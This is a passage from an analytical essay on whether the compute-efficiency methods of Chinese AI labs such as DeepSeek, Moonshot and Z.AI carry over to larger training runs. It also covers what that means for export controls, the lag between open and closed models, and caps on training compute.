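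The Decoder quotes a commentator, Somaia, who took K3 as evidence that scarcity had forced innovation and that a small laboratory can greatly reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, and its president, Yutong Zhang, has also said that limited compute pushed the company towards efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot evidently did not consider efficiency a substitute for scale. K3 was much larger than K2, and in the technical report, as genaiassembling summarizes it, Moonshot argued that open models had stayed near a trillion parameters for too long and would fall further behind unless their developers also scaled up pre-training.

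### Adoption by other developers

A lab with far more compute than DeepSeek could train a DeepSeek-style model at a much larger scale, which would be a stronger test of whether the efficiency gains carry over to large clusters. Much of the adoption of DeepSeek's methods by other developers is a narrower test.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models, separate from Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its two mixture-of-experts models follow DeepSeek's design of many small experts plus shared ones and, like V3, use ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers. The larger model shows that another team can use the design. But it has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, both fewer than V3, so it provides no evidence about the design's gain in larger runs.

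Other companies have started from the finished models. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Developers who add reinforcement learning to a Chinese base model can learn how well it responds to more training. This does not test the pre-training methods at a larger scale, because the pre-training is already done.

In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026), Raymond Feng and Lucca Bertoncini of Applied Compute, a company that sells model training, describe using K3 as the base for a coding agent. They had to redesign parts of their software because training a model this large strained communication and storage. Even a developer that gets the weights for free may need to do a lot of engineering to train them further.

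Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Inkling benefited from Kimi's outputs, so its performance is weak evidence of whether Moonshot's training methods work with more compute.

### The lag between open and closed models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier. Even if Chinese laboratories can keep pace with much less compute, their methods may not carry over to larger runs.

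In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This ratio probably overstates the difference in training compute. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out that AI adoption began later in China, so labs there can devote more of their compute to training.

But a steady lag shows only that two groups are improving at about the same rate. Suppose the effective compute of leading closed models grows 12-fold a year. The leaders then have about 2.3 times as much effective compute as a follower four months behind, and the lag stays at four months if the follower's effective compute also grows 12-fold a year. The follower could achieve this with four times as much compute and a threefold gain from methods that keep their full value in larger runs. It could also achieve it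 with six times as much compute and methods whose threefold gain shrinks to twofold in larger runs.

Distillation from closed models, training aimed at benchmarks, and closed laboratories' decisions to delay releases can also keep the lag short. Some open models come from developers that are not short of chips, so the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between constrained and well-supplied laboratories.

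A single figure for the lag also leaves out other differences. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Reported lags usually measure the first, but the second could be much longer if closed laboratories are speeding up or the follower runs short of compute. The lag also varies by subject, so a model can catch up in coding while remaining well behind in other areas.

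### What a clean test would need

Successful models also give too favorable a picture, because developers rarely publish the large runs they abandon. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Some of the rest probably went to methods that failed at larger scale, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

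To measure whether a recipe's gain carries over, one team could train an older and a newer recipe on the same data at several budgets, such as 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain at each. The team would have to tune both recipes with equal care. Changing one component at a time in some runs would show which methods produced the gain.

Training both recipes once at all four budgets would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, that is about 67 days on 10,000 H800s, not counting tuning. A test that stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a tenth of the compute, and DeepSeek could have run it on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips in about a month. A developer has little commercial reason to run such a test, because half the runs would use a recipe it already expects to be worse.

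The team would also need a dataset large enough for the biggest run, or it might mistake the effects of repeated text for a change in the recipe's gain. V4-Pro's training run used 33 trillion tokens and just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

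## Whether efficiency gained under scarcity produces a jump when chips arrive

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a think-tank commentary published nine days after R1, makes the case for a jump. It argues that Chinese engineers learned to train models efficiently because they were short of chips, and that China will inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips too. China would then have a "powerful combination" of computing capacity and efficient algorithms. If so, the export controls are building up an advantage for the laboratories Washington wants to hold back.

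The argument has four premises:

1. Scarcity leads laboratories to methods that they would not have found with plenty of chips.
2. Those methods still save compute in much larger runs.
3. Rivals with more chips do not have them.
4. The laboratory can use new hardware at once.

The size of the jump does not depend on why a laboratory has good methods. But judging the export controls requires knowing whether scarcity produced those methods, and the race between the two countries depends partly on whether rivals have them too.

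### Where the methods came from

Brookings reasoned that abundant computing power removes the pressure to use it well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Chinese researchers "come up with extremely smart algorithms" because they are short of compute, and that most advances in AI have come from algorithms, not hardware.

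Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, reported that Nvidia had written down its inventory by $5.5 billion shortly before Huang called export controls "a failure" in May 2025. The company's market share in China had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years. His 2025 complaint was also about Nvidia's Chinese competitors, not methods for training models. According to Quartz, he said the controls had given these companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster.

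CSIS partly accepts the argument, agreeing that efficiency was the most attractive line of research open to Chinese laboratories, especially the kinds that suit an H800. But it notes that every leading developer was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed, though mainly to trade faster. RAND adds that if a lack of compute improved research, startups with few chips would lead the field.

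The history of the mixture of experts, V3's most important saving, supports these objections. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues as an early use of the technique in language models. Shazeer worked at Google, which was not short of computing power, and the first export controls came five years later.

DeepSeek may not have been very short of chips either. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the big American AI companies had. He credited its innovations to talented engineers and wrote that the controls were "not the main factor". He leads a competitor and supports the controls, so he has an interest too. But High-Flyer's older chips also suggest that DeepSeek was not very short of them. When High-Flyer acquired its 10,000 A100s,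 only four other Chinese companies had as many, according to CSIS, and RAND's analysts suspect that DeepSeek's efficiency gains came partly from having that cluster.

A case from November 2026 fits Brookings' view better. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, so it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports Z.AI's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, a chip shortage may have pushed Z.AI towards a real improvement, although a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily take less compute to train.

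Nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have invented with free access to chips. Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, such as traffic between chips, more than it produced the large savings in operations.

### Ten times the compute

Suppose a laboratory's largest run uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as V3 used. At that size, its methods give a 3x gain over an older reference algorithm, so its effective compute is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory then receives enough chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

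The table compares outcomes under different assumptions about the gain. The last column converts the rise in effective compute into months of frontier progress, using CSIS's rough rate of 13.8x a year.

| The gain, after a tenfold increase in compute | Effective compute (FLOP) | Rise | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.4-fold to 7.2x, like the transformer's over the LSTM | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 24x | 15 |
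| Grows by 25 percent to 3.75x, like a mixture of experts' | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 12.5x | 12 |
| Stays at 3x | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 10x | 11 |
| Halves to 1.5x | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 5x | 7 |
| Disappears, leaving 1x | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x | 6 |

A laboratory that still used the old methods would also see its effective compute rise tenfold. An efficiency gain that is the same at every scale helps a laboratory both before and after the chips arrive, so it doesn't make the jump bigger. The jump is bigger only if the gain grows with scale, and at the rate estimated for a mixture of experts, that growth adds about a month.

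DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 make the bottom row look unlikely for a whole recipe, though they do not rule out a moderate decline.

The gains that are easiest to find with few chips may shrink in larger models. In Sanderson and colleagues' small GPT-2 experiments, the gain from rotary position encoding fell from 1.87x in a model with 50 million parameters to 1.35x in one with 110 million, and the gain from layer normalization fell from 1.84x to 1.42x. The gain from sparse attention rose from 0.52x to 0.96x. The 0.96x figure is probably too low, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1x.

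### Known methods and undiscovered ones

People sometimes say that algorithmic progress cannot accumulate without big clusters. How this would affect the jump when chips arrive depends on whether the methods are already known.

If the laboratory already has a method whose gain grows with compute, the new chips will add more effective compute than its small tests suggested. A method that gives a 3x gain at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have given only 1.92x in a test at 3 × 10²² FLOP if the gain grows by 25 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that treated 1.92x as a fixed multiplier would expect 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute from a first big run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would get 1.1 × 10²⁶, nearly twice as much, without discovering anything new.

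If the laboratory still has to find the method, as in the cases where small experiments mislead, it won't benefit from the method as soon as new chips arrive. Suppose it has ten shelved ideas and tests each with two runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, one with the idea and one without. The tests take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as its old largest run. They would have occupied all of V3's cluster for about three months, but take about nine days on ten times as many chips, plus however long people need to prepare the tests and understand the results.

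The jump would therefore come in two stages. The laboratory could first start a large run with known methods, then use what it learned from new experiments in a later run. The second stage might be larger or smaller than the first, and the laboratory could not predict which from its old tests.

### A rival that reads the same papers

Now suppose a rival trains at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP throughout. The table shows the rival's lead in effective compute before and after the laboratory's tenfold increase.

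| How the gain changes | Lead if the rival uses the same methods | Lead if the rival lacks them |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3x | 100x, then 10x | 33x, then 3.3x |
| Grows by 25 percent per tenfold increase | 156x, then 12.5x | 33x, then 2.7x |
| Shrinks to 1.5x at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1x at 3 × 10²⁶ | 33x, then 6.7x | 33x, then 6.7x |

If the laboratory and its larger rival use the same methods, an efficiency gain that is constant across scales cancels out, and the rival's lead falls from 100x to 10x, just as it would if neither had become more efficient. A gain that grows with scale helps the rival more than the laboratory that published it. A gain that shrinks with scale favors the laboratory, because the rival cannot use it, but this advantage fades as the laboratory's own runs grow. If the two ever trained at the same scale, any shared gain would cancel out.

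The columns in which the rival lacks the methods apply to few of DeepSeek's innovations. CSIS says that DeepSeek described all or nearly all of them in detail and that American companies were already adopting them by early 2025. It also says that some of those companies had found several of the innovations earlier and kept them private. CSIS concluded that the methods could benefit American firms more than Chinese ones.

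Secrecy puts the constrained laboratory at a disadvantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, which described the architecture, data and algorithms, with its GPT-4 paper, which gave almost no such information. Frontier developers' findings now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. If the rival in the example had an unpublished 2x gain on top of the shared methods, its lead with a constant gain would be 200x, then 20x.

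### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of efficiency. Under the access effect, it takes less money to train a model to a given level of performance, so more developers can do it. Under the performance effect, the same money buys a better model. They write performance as a function of spending, p = f(i), and assume that the function rises everywhere as hardware and algorithms improve:

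f_later(i) > f_earlier(i) for every level of spending i

The largest spender therefore reaches a new capability first and has advanced further by the time smaller developers reach it. The inequality can hold even if the gain grows or shrinks with scale, but it fails if a method makes the largest runs worse and no alternative is available.

With the numbers above, if all training runs stay the same size and methods improve by a constant 3x a year for everyone, the laboratory at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches any given capability about 4.2 years after the rival. Ten times the chips would cut that lag to 2.1 years. The rival would still be ahead, because its methods would have kept improving during those two years.

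There are exceptions. Where performance has a ceiling, the leader stops improving and followers catch up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. But in a contest such as algorithmic trading, a small lead can be worth a lot, because traders profit from being slightly better than their opponents.

Amodei's argument for export controls relies on the performance effect. He wrote that when training gets cheaper, companies put the savings into a bigger run instead of buying fewer chips, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. He thought DeepSeek's efficiency made the controls more important, because once everyone had the same methods, the number of chips would decide who had the better model. If China could not get millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, he thought, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead.

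The market reacted roughly as he described. CSIS reports that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose after DeepSeek's releases, and that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend nearly 50 percent more on chips and data centers in 2025 than in 2024. Other causes could have contributed, but demand for chips did not fall.

Amodei and Brookings agree that efficient methods and plentiful chips would be powerful together. They disagree mostly about whether China will get the chips. Brookings thought China would inevitably make its own, which makes the controls look self-defeating. Amodei thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. If Chinese laboratories have learned under scarcity to do much more with each chip, that is also a reason for Washington to keep withholding chips.

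### Putting new chips to work

The laboratory also has to install the chips, adapt its software and find something to train on. Huang told Patel, without giving figures, that China has data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered", so space and electricity might not cause much delay. Adapting the software may not take long either if the new chips belong to the same Nvidia family. Moving to Huawei's chips is harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is rewriting its libraries for CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

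Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. CSIS interprets this as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. If so, better chips would bring a further gain of up to 4x. But V3's H800s processed slightly more tokens per second than the H100s in Nvidia's benchmark, so DeepSeek had probably removed most of the penalty by then, and better chips would remove only the rest.

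The supply of training text could be a tighter limit. Under Chinchilla's rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many tokens. V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, so a run with ten times its compute would need about 47 trillion, well above V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The lab could repeat text or make the model larger than the rule recommends, but either would use the new compute less efficiently.

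Serving customers may also take up much of the new capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for K3 had exceeded its computing power, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek's chatbot users began running into limits on 15 November, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). If a laboratory that had used all its chips for training increased its supply tenfold and used half of the added chips to serve customers, its training compute would rise only 5.5-fold.

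### When the supply shrinks instead

In late 2026, the American rule on overseas data centers threatened to take computing power away, providing a partial test of the reverse case, in which laboratories lose chips. Moonshot does not seem to expect scarcity to improve its methods quickly enough to maintain its pace. The Business Times, citing an unnamed person who knows the company's operations, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027.

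If a laboratory lost half its computing power and found no new savings, one would expect the interval to double. But the report does not say how much of Moonshot's capacity is overseas, so the forecast does not show whether the company expects better methods to help. The forecast also describes a complete loss of access, while Moonshot has been trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

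Z.AI's troubles have two causes that are hard to separate. One of The Business Times' sources said that American companies' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was delayed, and that the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware likewise cites both chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation as reasons the Chinese lag could grow from 3–6 months to about nine.

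The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes a worried industry. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined measures a short-term "total lockdown". Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors they expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips. Caixin reports that as model development slowed, several companies looked to application suites and other products for growth.

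These reports suggest that a loss of compute slows laboratories down within months. They provide little evidence about whether a longer shortage would lead to better algorithms, which could take years to develop. If it did, the gains might appear first on Huawei's chips.

### Limits on the size of training runs

A treaty that capped training runs would make compute scarce for everybody. Forethought discusses a proposal to set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out V3. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so developers could train more capable models each year without exceeding the cap. It would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which the proposal acknowledges is controversial.

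Forethought argues that such a cap would erode more slowly if past gains depended on growing compute. If better methods raised efficiency 3x a year, a capped run would be about 240 times as effective after five years. The original MIT results imply that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled only about every 13 months, or about 25x in five years. Future gains may be even slower, because if the switch to the transformer supplied 91x of the total of 155x, all the other changes together supplied just 1.7x in eight years.

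A cap would therefore stay effective longer than its designers assumed, and the case for policing research would be weaker. But the MIT accounting leaves out most improvements in data and later training, so Forethought has to assume that reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also still allow runs large enough for much of today's reinforcement learning. The NanoGPT speedrun gained about 30x in two years at a tiny fixed size, though some of its tricks may work only at that size.

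Consistent with this, Sanderson and colleagues expect models to keep improving even if the world's computing power stopped growing. A cap on computing power, like an export control, would therefore slow progress but not end it.

The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought gives the example of *AI 2040*, a proposal in which the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. This policy would be hard to sustain if algorithmic gains grow with compute, because methods that are barely noticeable today would become obvious. A 1.1x gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 4.2x at 10³² FLOP if it rose by 25 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, and about 210x if it rose as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

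Delay could also make a discovery more disruptive. In Forethought's example, a method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain if discovered after years of growth in compute. For the gain to grow that much over the millionfold increase in compute planned in *AI 2040*, it would have to rise about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase. That is faster than the estimates for a mixture of experts but slower than the estimate for the transformer.

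### Methods that may be waiting at larger scales

The slow progress measured at fixed compute could be a poor predictor of future progress. Forethought suggests thinking of algorithms as separate pools, each of which opens when training runs reach a certain size and which researchers then explore over the following years. The pool available at 10¹⁸ FLOP may have held little besides the transformer, but we can't infer from that how much there is to find at 10²⁸ or 10³² FLOP.

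This matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without additional hardware. Evidence that past gains needed growing compute seems to make such an explosion less likely. But if larger scales make more methods available, AI systems might have much more to discover in an explosion that began after a big increase in compute. Forethought supports this idea with two analogies: the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things no other primate's can, and organizing 10,000 people well probably achieves more than organizing ten. The analogies make the idea plausible but don't provide an estimate of how many methods larger scales would make available.

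The laboratory that moves from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might likewise find methods that it could not have discovered through tests on its old chips, and the second stage of the jump could then exceed the first. But it would not be the first to work at that scale. Pilz and colleagues identify GPT-4, from 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so American laboratories have had years to search for such methods. They would probably already know some of what the newcomer found, without having published it.
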